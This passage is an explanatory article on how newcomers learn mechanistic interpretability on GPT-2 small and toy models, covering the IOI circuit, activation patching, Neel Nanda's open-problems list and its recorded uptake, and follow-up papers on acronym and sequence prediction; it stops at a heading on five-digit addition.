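# Learning interpretability on small models: open-problem lists, exercise courses and mentorship programs, and what their participants produced

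## What a beginner in interpretability does, and why on a small model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. On the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who worked on the subject at Anthropic before joining DeepMind, compared this to recovering a program's source code from the compiled binary. A trained network performs some task competently, but its parameters are a very long list of numbers with no description of the algorithm they carry out, so researchers try to work out that algorithm.

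Since late 2022, newcomers have been able to enter interpretability through published lists of open problems, exercise courses and mentorship programs. Many did their first work on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, or on toy models, very small networks that researchers train only to study them. To judge what these newcomers produced, a reader needs to know what a beginner's work involves, and to follow that work, a reader needs to know a little about the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

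### The parts of a transformer

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name such as "Mary" is a single token in GPT-2, while a rarer one may take several.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a series of additions. At every position in the text, the model holds a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The vector begins as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

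Attention heads and MLP layers add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, collects information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. One set of matrices determines the weights and another determines the information that moves, so a researcher can study which positions a head draws from separately from what it copies. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all) and one MLP.

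After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3.5, the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John".

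Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLPs, apart from a rescaling step. A beginner can therefore calculate how much each head directly adds to the logit for "Mary" relative to the logit for "John". This calculation misses any head that matters only because a later head uses its output, and most of the interesting heads are of this kind.

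### The circuit for "Mary"

A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The field's standard teaching example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They named this task indirect object identification (IOI). Three steps are enough to solve it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

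GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of the 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from templates, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 study of the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it counted an answer as correct only if the right name scored above every other token, not just the other name. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, produce most of the model's behavior on the task.

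| Group | Heads | Claimed role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look from the second "John" back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
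| Name mover heads | 3 | Look from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the name they look at |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

Three of the duplicate token and induction heads have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues label them "fuzzy". Induction heads, which appear often in this literature, normally continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying whatever followed it. Here, unexpectedly, their output points to the position of the repeated name.

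### Activation patching, with numbers

How would anyone get evidence for a table like that? The basic experiment is activation patching, in which the researcher copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and looks for a change in the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and store the internal activations. The right answer is "Mary".
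2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one detail, "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". Now the right answer is "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen component with the value stored from the clean run.

The measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The numbers below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

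| Run (invented numbers) | Logit "Mary" | Logit "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.0 | 14.0 | +4.0 |
| Corrupted | 14.0 | 16.0 | −2.0 |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 15.5 | 14.5 | +1.0 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 14.1 | 16.0 | −1.9 |

To make components comparable, researchers rescale the result:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For head A this gives (1.0 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 3.0 / 6.0 = 0.5, so patching that head moves the output halfway from the corrupted answer to the clean one. For head B the score is 0.1 / 6.0, or about 0.02, so patching it has almost no effect. A score of 1 means full recovery, and a negative score means the patch pushed the output further towards "John".

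The beginner then repeats step 3 for every component and plots the scores. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a practice notebook, does this for IOI with eight prompts. The actual averages are +3.55 for the clean prompts and −3.55 for the corrupted ones. They have opposite signs and equal size because each prompt also serves as the corrupted version of its partner. When the notebook patches the whole residual stream at one layer and one position, almost all the information that matters is at the third name in the sentence (the repeated one, and the only word that differs between the two prompts) until about layer 7, and it has moved to the last word by the end of layer 8. Patching single heads then identifies a few in the middle layers that probably move this information, so a beginner can recover the outline of the circuit in an afternoon.

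Interpreting the scores correctly takes more care than producing them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching clean values into a corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two experiments can give different results. If a behaviour needs both head A and head B, restoring only one of them does nothing, so the first experiment misses both. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the second experiment finds both. If either head is enough on its own, the first experiment finds both and the second misses both.

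The choice of prompts also limits what can be learned from a score. Both prompts above call for a person's name, so the experiment cannot find the components that make GPT-2 predict a name rather than another kind of word. And since the corrupted run strongly favours "John", a patch that merely damages the model will lower the logit for "John" and so improve the score. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. In the invented table, patching head A raises the logit for "Mary" by 1.5 as well as lowering the logit for "John" by 1.5, which would be hard to attribute to damage.

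### How good the evidence for the circuit is

Wang and colleagues used a finer version of the technique, path patching, which changes a head's effect on one chosen target and holds its influence through other heads fixed. They worked backwards from the output and first found three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) with the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. These heads placed on average 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers simulated each head attending to a single name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The label "name mover" is therefore based on the heads' attention and copying as well as their patching scores. The researchers then looked for the heads that steer the name movers' attention, and continued back to the early layers.

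They then tested the whole circuit by replacing every head outside it with that head's average activation over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came at least as close to the full model.

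A harder test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and see whether the two still behave alike. They did when the researchers removed randomly chosen heads or one whole group at a time. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of 3.09, compared with the full model's score of 3.56. The circuit was therefore missing something that GPT-2 small uses for this task. The backup heads were an earlier sign of this, since knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs alone, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

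The most persuasive evidence is probably a prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised how often the model scored the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a control sentence that mentioned the already repeated name once more, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

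The study took five researchers and a lot of manual inspection, and a simple sweep over heads does not reproduce all of it. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time, swapping the names and measuring the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Every head they flagged belonged to the published circuit. A first sweep is therefore a decent way to find candidates, but it is not enough to identify the whole circuit. Its results also hold only for the kind of prompt used in the experiment. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later studied how far the IOI circuit extends to other prompt formats.

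### Why GPT-2 small

Much of the appeal of a small model is that it needs little memory. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, according to Hugging Face, which distributes it. At four bytes each, they take up 496 megabytes, which any laptop can hold. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model whose weights anyone can download, is about 3,300 times the size of GPT-2 small. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone would need roughly 810 gigabytes.

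Running time matters as much as memory, because every patch needs its own run of the model. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs, and testing every head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 14,400. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the same family, the position-by-position test takes 120,000 runs, and each run is slower. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calls patching "pretty OK" on small models and impractical for fine-grained work on large ones. He instead estimates all the patches at once from two forward runs and one backward run. He presents this as a way to generate hypotheses, because the estimate is decent for the output of a single head but bad for a whole residual stream.

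A small model also has fewer components to examine. In a model with 144 attention heads, a person can view every attention pattern, and the plot of patching scores fits on a screen.

Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic because he was frustrated with the open-source software for looking inside models. The library loads a language model, stores any internal activation and lets the user edit or replace activations while the model runs, so the patching experiment above needs only a few lines of code. Its opening example runs GPT-2 on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. In the accompanying note, Nanda tells newcomers that many important open problems "can be solved with a small model in a Colab notebook" (Colab is Google's service for running code in a web browser). By 2026 the library supported more than 9,000 models, so a lack of software is no longer much of a reason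 to stay with GPT-2, though memory and running time still are.

IOI itself has practical attractions that have outlived the novelty of the result. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* lists several: the answer is one token and therefore easy to score, the names and sentence patterns vary in controlled ways, and there is published work to compare with. For a learner the last of these cuts both ways. A known answer lets beginners check their own work. It also means that finding the circuit again proves little, all the more so now that language models can recite it: *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads, while crediting the discovery to Anthropic. (Wang and his co-authors worked at Redwood Research, one of them also at UC Berkeley.)

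None of these reasons shows that a small model is the right thing to study. Nanda makes a separate scientific argument for toy models. Some toy models isolate a single phenomenon, such as superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. He said on AXRP that whether findings carry over to larger models was an empirical question without much data yet.

### Three ways in

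A problem list, such as Nanda's 200 Concrete Open Problems, gives readers unanswered questions to work on unsupervised. An exercise course, such as ARENA, sets tasks with solutions; one of its tutorials replicates the IOI study. In a mentorship program, such as MATS, an experienced researcher supervises each participant's own project. The three routes share material. The TransformerLens page refers beginners to both the problem list and ARENA, and MATS participants received an earlier draft of *How to use and interpret activation patching* in July 2023, according to the forum version of that guide.

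Each route can be judged by how many of its participants went on to publish anything, whether a peer-reviewed paper, a preprint or a forum post. It can also be judged by whether the problems they worked on mattered, meaning that an answer would change how people understand capable models or make them safe. Publications are easier to assess, but anyone can read an open-problem list without signing up, so even the number of people who used one is hard to know.

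## The 200 Concrete Open Problems list of December 2022

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a sequence of eleven posts that he launched in December 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share their work. One post introduces the sequence, one is a guide to getting started for beginners, and the other nine each cover a category of problem, such as circuits in tiny language models or networks that play games.

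Nanda wrote the list mainly for newcomers who wanted to know where to begin. He argued that the field was so young that many easy results had yet to be found, and that a beginner could reach some of them with a small model or one that someone else had trained. He warns in the introduction that he concentrated on questions where progress would come most easily and set aside many "impactful problems and directions that are less concrete", so the list should not be read as a ranking by importance. He starred the problems he found exciting, but described this as a matter of personal taste.

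### Grades, notebook and models

Each problem has a difficulty grade.

| Grade | Nanda's description | Time he expected |
|---|---|---|
| A | A good problem for beginners | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation |
| B | Within a beginner's reach, but a substantial project | At least several weeks |
| C | Harder or vaguer, and unsuitable as a first project | Up to a two- or three-month internship |
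| D | Ambitious, but only a rough idea | No estimate, because the solver must first plan the project |

Nanda called the grades "very rough subjective guesses". He gave many problems a range, such as B–C, because each had an easy version and a hard one.

Nanda also advised readers not to start from scratch, since they could copy a notebook that analyses GPT-2 small and change the name of the model it loads. He released 12 models with one to four layers to accompany the post on toy language models. Four have attention heads and no MLPs. Four have MLPs with GELU, the activation function GPT-2 uses (the non-linear step between an MLP's two matrices). Four have MLPs with SoLU, an activation function that researchers at Anthropic had proposed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. Python code made up 20% of the training text, and Nanda suggested that beginners look at code first because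 it is more regular than prose. He suggested they look for something to study on Neuroscope, his website showing the passages that most strongly activate each neuron in a range of models.

### What solving a problem involves

The first problem on the list is "How far can you get deeply reverse engineering a neuron in a 1L model?", where 1L means one layer. A neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP computes between its two matrices. At the time, Nanda knew of no published example of a fully understood neuron in a transformer.

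A one-layer model makes the problem manageable because only the final matrix comes after the neuron. Write x for the residual stream vector that the MLP reads. Then, apart from some rescaling:

input to the neuron: z = w_in · x + b

effect on the logit of token t: f(z) × (w_out · u_t)

Here w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights, b is a constant, f is the activation function, and u_t is the part of the final matrix for token t. The product w_out · u_t does not depend on the text, so the solver needs to calculate only once which tokens the neuron promotes. The input x is the sum of a vector for the current token, a vector for its position and the outputs of the attention heads. The solver can therefore split z into a contribution from each.

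Another suggested problem is to look for neurons that respond to a pair of tokens, such as one that predicts "sundae" after "ice cream". In an invented example, suppose that "cream" as the current token adds 2 to z, a head carrying "ice" from the previous position adds another 2, and b is −3. The neuron detects the pair because z is 1 when both words are present, which activates it, but −1 when only one is, and GELU then outputs about −0.16, close to zero.

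To complete the problem, the solver would run the model on a lot of ordinary text, find the cases where this explanation fails and account for them. An attention head can also make a rougher version of the same prediction without any MLP, by attending from "cream" to "ice" and directly raising the logit for "sundae". Nanda's tips include ruling out simpler explanations like this one.

One A-grade problem in the algorithms category is to train a small transformer to write out a short list of numbers in ascending order, and then work out how the trained model does it. A beginner can complete the whole project. A natural guess is that, at each step, an attention head attends to the smallest number larger than the one just written. The solver can check this by plotting the attention weights, and then try lists on which such a head should fail, such as those with repeated numbers. Training data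 is easy to generate, and the right answer is always known. Nanda considered tasks like this much easier than language and less useful, though good for practice and for trying out techniques.

A third example, also graded A, extends the IOI study: "Understand IOI in the Stanford mistral models. Does the same circuit arise?" These models are copies of GPT-2 that Stanford researchers trained from different random starting weights. The solver can reuse nearly all of Redwood's published code to look for name movers, S-inhibition heads and the other groups. Because the starting weights differ, equivalent heads may be in different positions, so the solver has to compare what the heads do. If the same groups appear in every copy, the circuit is probably a general solution to the task; otherwise, the map of 26 heads may apply to little more than one training run.

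The entries become vaguer as the grades rise, and some leave most of the project for the reader to design. One C-grade problem is "What's up with few-shot learning? How does it work?" Few-shot learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. One D-grade problem is only a suggestion to explore the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task alone.

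### Nanda's argument for toy language models

A toy language model learns to predict ordinary text, as a large one does, whereas the sorting model above learns an artificial task. Nanda's obvious reason for studying toy language models was that they are easier to understand. People can read both the input text and the predictions, and one or two layers leave little room for complications in between. He gave two answers to the obvious objection that researchers ultimately want to understand models like GPT-3, which interpreting a toy model does not achieve.

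His first answer was that toy models may contain circuits that recur in large models. His example was the induction head, which he and his colleagues at Anthropic found in two-layer attention-only models and then in every other model they examined. Knowing about induction heads later helped Wang and colleagues understand the IOI circuit. Whether this happens often depends on what Nanda called universality, which is whether separately trained networks converge on the same algorithms or each find their own way of doing a task.

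Induction heads are good evidence that networks sometimes converge on the same circuits. But they are a single case, which Nanda picked because it was a striking success. A better test would count how many of all the circuits found in toy models also appear in larger ones. Nanda offered no such count, and very few circuits were understood in 2022.

His second answer was that toy models teach people how to reverse-engineer a network, including which concepts help and which tools work. He said early work on toy models had clarified his own picture of the transformer, especially the central role of the residual stream and the separation between which positions an attention head attends to and what information it moves. But he was less sure about this benefit, writing that some lessons from toy models can mislead and that some techniques that work well on them seem to work less well elsewhere.

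The neuron problem above illustrates how that can happen. In a one-layer model, the neuron's direct effect on the logits is its entire effect, so the calculation with w_out is complete. In GPT-2 small, the same calculation misses whatever later layers do with the neuron's output, as it does for attention heads. A student who learned the method on a one-layer model and applied it to GPT-2 small would get a precise number that might have little to do with the neuron's overall effect.

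Nanda's overall guess was that lessons from toy models carry over well enough to justify a lot of exploration, if researchers also test carefully how far they do. He added that he would learn something important from being proven wrong. I think his argument depends heavily on those tests, because without them nobody can tell which toy results apply to the models people care about.

### What the 339 rows ask for

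Jay Bailey, a reader of the sequence, copied the problems into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* so that people could sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. Another reader, Kunvar, turned the spreadsheet into *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a filterable online document on Coda. It has 339 rows, more than the 200 in the sequence's title, partly because many rows are variations on one question. For example, four consecutive rows cover how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two, with a different suggested method in each.

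The table below counts the rows in the Coda document by category and difficulty grade. Where Nanda gave a range of grades, the document keeps only one, usually the easier one, so the counts make the list look slightly easier than he intended.

| Category | Rows | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 |
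| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Learned features in language models | 63 | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **339** | **64** | **169** | **91** | **15** |

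"Circuits in the wild" means circuits in real language models, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. More than two thirds of the rows have grade A or B, which fits Nanda's aim of giving beginners something to do. But only 64 rows (19%) are A-grade problems that he thought a prepared beginner could finish within two weeks. Of those, 25 are in the category on learned features, where many tasks are to browse Neuroscope for neurons of a given type.

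Many rows name no model, so counting them by model requires a rule. In the count below, a row belongs to the toy group if it or its subheading mentions a network of one to four layers, Nanda's SoLU or GELU models, or a network trained on an artificial task. It belongs to the GPT-2 group if it mentions GPT-2, a model of similar size, or the IOI task. Rows that mention none of these take their category's default, if it has a clear one, which is a toy model for "Toy language models" and "Algorithmic problems" and GPT-2 for "Circuits in the wild". Another reader applying the same rule would probably place a few rows differently.

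| Model the row calls for | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 120 | 35% |
| GPT-2 scale | 53 | 16% |
| Larger language model | 7 | 2% |
| Image model or reinforcement learning agent | 36 | 11% |
| No particular language model | 123 | 36% |

Only seven rows specify a larger language model. They include problems on how GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, translates between languages, and on how larger models add two-digit numbers. The 123 problems in the last group could also be studied in a larger model, but a beginner who copied the recommended notebook would already have had GPT-2 small loaded.

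The list therefore includes few of the tests that Nanda's own argument depends on. One exception is a problem that involves training a tiny model on a version of IOI and comparing its solution with the circuit in GPT-2 small. That comparison tests whether findings carry over from a toy model to a small real one, but not whether they carry over the much larger gap from GPT-2 small to GPT-3.

### Recorded uptake

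According to the description of a small play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), 12 problems had existing work listed on 20 July 2023, about seven months after the list's launch. That is 3.5% of the 339 rows.

Later entries in the Coda document add little. Its *Card View for COP* page marks existing work on 13 rows and lists 12 dated sign-ups from people who intended to work on a problem. The latest sign-up is from 18 April 2024, and five of the 12 came from Kunvar, who built the document.

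The market's creator planned to resolve it to the share of problems for which the Coda document listed work from before 2025. Traders put that share at 23% while the market was open. How the market resolved is unconfirmed. The rule would give about 4% if applied literally to the 13 flagged rows, though the creator had reserved the right to use the spreadsheet if the Coda document became obviously untrustworthy.

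Neither the spreadsheet nor the Coda document is complete, since each has sign-ups that the other lacks. For the first 98 problems, the spreadsheet lists existing work on 19, including all nine that the Coda document flags. It also has later sign-ups, the last from May 2025. Five people signed up after July 2024, when Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended the list as a source of problems.

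Even a perfectly synchronised table would undercount work on the problems, because entries are voluntary. A person who solves a problem has to know the table exists and leave a comment, which the maintainer then has to approve. Researchers who publish a paper on a listed question have little reason to do this, and some may never have seen the list. Beginners who give up on a problem after a week have even less reason to report it.

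The tables can also overstate what people achieved, since work listed as "existing work" may not solve the problem. Of the 19 entries in the spreadsheet, five link to a preprint and five to a blog or forum post. The other nine link to code, shared documents, a project page or coursework, and one contributor offers only "a partial solution". Some entries address a different problem from the one in their row. For example, the row on addition in larger models links to two forum posts about a toy transformer that does two-digit subtraction.

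With those limits in mind, the pattern of entries is still informative. Among the first 98 problems, 8 of the 18 with grade A have existing work, compared with 8 of the 54 with grade B and 3 of the 24 with grade C. By category the differences are larger:

| Category | Rows | Rows with existing work in the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 6 |
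| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 11 |

Five of the seven algorithmic problems that Nanda labelled as beginner problems have an entry, although one entry seems to belong to a neighbouring row. So the recorded work is concentrated on the tasks he considered easiest and least useful. The category for which he had trained 12 models and written a detailed defence has no recorded work and one sign-up. Traders in a companion market, *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems*, had expected this category to supply 14% of the solved problems.

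Voluntary reporting could explain some of this gap if people who finish a tidy exercise are more willing to share it. The problems themselves probably matter too, because a model that sorts numbers comes with a task and a measure of success, which a model that predicts general text lacks.

### A reader who had the model but no task

One reader described this difficulty in a comment under the post on toy language models. The reader had chosen the neuron problem, loaded the one-layer SoLU model into a notebook, and was "now feeling a bit lost". The IOI tutorial had a specific benchmark, but here the reader did not know what the model could do and so had no capability to measure. Testing the model on a prepared list of capabilities would restrict the search to those capabilities, and looking at attention patterns on random text seemed inefficient.

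Nanda replied that the reader should look through Neuroscope for an interesting neuron and use it to find a task that the model performs fairly consistently. Ideally the task would have a predictable structure, like IOI, so that the reader could generate prompts. If the reader got stuck, he advised looking at as much of the model's behaviour as possible until something stood out.

He also suggested searching more systematically by running the SoLU model and the one-layer attention-only model on the same text and picking out the tokens to which the SoLU model gives a much higher log probability. Since only the SoLU model has an MLP, the MLP probably matters for predicting those tokens.

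Nanda recommended raising any log probability below −6 to −6 before comparing the models, so that the search returns tokens that the SoLU model predicts reasonably well. Without this correction, if the right token had a log probability of −7 in the SoLU model and −12 in the attention-only model, the gap would be 5 even though both models failed to predict the token, with probabilities of about 0.09% and 0.0006%. With the correction, both values become −6 and the gap disappears.

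None of this advice was in the problem as listed, and a beginner could hardly have worked out the cutoff without first making the mistake. The problem supplied a question and a model, but the reader had to choose a neuron, find a behaviour and decide what would count as an explanation. Nanda acknowledged in his introduction that good research is a difficult skill and especially hard to learn without a mentor. He wrote that he could take on only so many people himself, and suggested that readers approach more junior researchers, such as PhD students at their own university.

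## Papers that answered problems on the list

Four papers from 2023 and 2024 at least partly answer questions that Nanda listed in December 2022. They explain how GPT-2 small predicts acronyms, how it continues sequences such as "1 2 3", how a one-layer model adds five-digit numbers, and what the IOI circuit's negative name movers do on ordinary text. Their authors range from a hackathon entrant with little experience to a co-author of the original IOI study. None of the papers cites the list, and they don't appear in its Coda copy, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

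### Three-letter acronyms, worked in full

Problem 2.4, which Nanda graded B, is to explain how a model completes a phrase such as "the Ringmaster Friendship Union (" with "RFU". García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo studied this in GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, which they published at AISTATS 2024, a peer-reviewed conference on machine learning and statistics. All three worked in the software and computing department of the University of Alicante, García-Carrasco on a predoctoral contract.

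GPT-2 stores common words and letter combinations as single tokens, which complicates acronym prediction. To give every prompt the same layout, García-Carrasco and colleagues kept only nouns that split into a capital letter and a remainder, such as "C" and "ane" for "Cane", which cut their list from 6,775 nouns to 381. They also kept only acronyms that split into three separate letters. They built 800 prompts from these nouns and acronyms, such as "The Cane Knee Lender (", which the model should continue with "CKL". Because the phrases are nonsense, GPT-2 small is very unlikely to have memorised their acronyms.

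They scored each letter of the answer as follows:

score = logit of the correct letter − highest logit among the other capital letters

The average was 2.22, which makes the correct letter about 9.2 times as probable as the most probable incorrect letter, so the model can do the task. The paper converts this into a "probability difference" of about 90.2%, but that number is the correct letter's share when only the two letters are compared (9.2 / 10.2). The difference between the two shares is about 80%.

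To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched corrupted activations into clean runs. This direction of patching tests which activations are necessary. They used three kinds of corruption, shown here for the third letter of "CKL". Head 8.11 is head 11 in layer 8, with both numbered from zero.

| Source of the patched activations | What differs | Heads that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| The Cane Knee Tandem (CK | The word whose letter comes next | 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4 |
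| The Ego Icy Lender (CK | The earlier words | 1.0, 2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 8.11, 10.10 |
| The Cane Knee Lender (BJ | The letters already written | Not broken down by head |

When García-Carrasco and colleagues changed the word whose letter comes next, patching the residual stream at that word's capital letter lowered the score by up to 5 in the early layers. From layer 8 onwards, patching lowered the score at the last letter written instead, which is where the model makes its prediction. Something in those layers must therefore move information about the capital letter to that position. The four heads in the top row are the obvious candidates because they attend from the last letter written to the capital letter of the next word. The researchers named them letter movers.

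Letter movers also rely on information about which word comes next. Changing the letters already written did more damage than changing the earlier words, so this information seems to come mainly from the letter the model has just written. A smaller part comes from the words themselves. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 pass a word's initial forward to the next word, and heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 then move it to the end of the prompt. Heads 8.11 and 10.10 are also letter movers, and the full circuit has eight heads, about 5% of the model's total.

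The researchers tested the circuit by replacing heads with their average output over the dataset. When they replaced every head, the score was negative. Restoring only head 8.11 raised the score for the third letter from about −1 to about 2, and restoring all eight of the circuit's heads brought performance to the full model's level or slightly above it.

They also checked the copying without running any prompts. They took the vector for each capital letter with a space before it, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a letter mover head writes, and converted the result into logits. When they summed the results over the four heads, each letter mostly raised its own logit. The pattern is faint for head 8.11 alone, so the evidence for copying is stronger for the group than for any single head.

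When the model predicts the first letter, it has no written letter to go by, so it needs another way to pick "Cane" over "Lender". Swapping the position vectors that GPT-2 adds to the first and third capital letters hardly changed where attention head 8.11 attended, although these vectors had seemed the natural source. García-Carrasco and colleagues then tried an idea from an earlier study of a four-layer attention-only model. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens have more candidates and tend to give less attention to the marker at the start of the text. The amount they give it therefore indicates their position. When the researchers swapped these amounts between the first and third capital letters, together with the position vectors, the model's average first prediction changed from the first word's letter to the third's. Swaps between neighbouring words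 did very little, perhaps because the amounts are too similar. This is a small example of what Nanda hoped for, since a clue from a toy model helped to explain a larger one.

There is good evidence that these heads determine which letter GPT-2 small predicts, but less evidence about how the model detects that an acronym should come next. As with the IOI prompts, patching cannot reveal components that respond to features shared by the clean and corrupted versions, such as the open bracket here. Replacing a head's output with its average also preserves any constant response to the bracket, and the score compares only capital letters. This may partly explain why patching the MLPs seemed to make no difference.

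The answer also covers fewer cases than the question. "Group" and "Union", from Nanda's example, are common enough that GPT-2 almost certainly stores each as one token, with no separate capital letter to copy. The researchers got the same results with made-up words, but their initial capital was also a separate token. The researchers also excluded acronyms containing Q, U or X because few common nouns begin with those letters, so "RFU" could not have been in their dataset.

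### Continuing a sequence

Problem 2.2, also graded B, asks how models continue familiar sequences such as numbers or days of the week. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) compared how models continue sequences of numerals, number words and months, using GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B, which is about 56 times as large. Lan worked at Apart Research, which runs hackathons, Torr at the University of Oxford, and Barez at both. The paper first appeared as a preprint in November 2023.

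For GPT-2 small, the researchers wrote 1,536 prompts per task with the sequence placed among unrelated words, as in a list of people born in February, March and April. They then pruned the full model by replacing each head and MLP in turn with its average output on prompts whose sequence was scrambled ("1 2 3" became "8 1 4"). If the model kept at least 80% of its logit difference, they removed the component permanently. They swept from the last layer to the first and back again until they could remove no more components.

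Lan and colleagues found that this kind of pruning can produce several slightly different circuits with similar scores, so they focused on the heads that most of the circuits shared. The table shows how much performance drops when one of these heads is removed from the circuit.

| Model | Head | Claimed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4 | Detects neighbouring members of a sequence | −33% | −34% | −73% |
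| GPT-2 small | 7.11 | Carries this to the last token | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| GPT-2 small | 9.1 | Promotes the next member | −35% | −28% | −43% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.25 | Like 4.4 | −29% | −21% | −13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.17 | Like 9.1 | −57% | −40% | −27% |

The researchers tested whether head 4.4 responds to order or only groups similar words. They gave the model months in order and numerals out of order. In head 4.4, months attended to earlier months but numerals did not attend to earlier numerals, so its attention depends on order. In head 1.5, both months and numerals attended to earlier tokens of the same kind.

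The MLP in layer 9 probably contributes more to the counting than head 9.1, although the head looks like the part responsible. Removing that MLP reduced performance by more than 90%. The researchers also applied the final matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there, and for most prompts the right answer did not appear until after that MLP. Gould and colleagues had independently found heads of this kind, known as "successor heads", at about the same time. These results suggest that a successor head alone does not explain how a model continues a sequence.

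The comparison with Llama is encouraging but looser than it appears in the table. It rests on similar attention patterns and on the effects of removing heads, and the researchers counted a head as important in Llama if removing it lowered performance by 12% on average, compared with 20% in GPT-2 small. Most MLPs were also necessary in Llama, but not in GPT-2 small. The best evidence is that Llama's head 20.17 scored 33.3% on a test of whether a head turns each item into its successor, while the average head scored 0.46%.

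Removing the heads found for any one of the three tasks also made Llama fail on 96–100% of sequences that go up in steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100, compared with 4–28% when random heads were removed. So the heads are not specific to counting by ones. Removing them also damages arithmetic, which suggests they may serve a broader purpose with numbers.

### Five-digit addition

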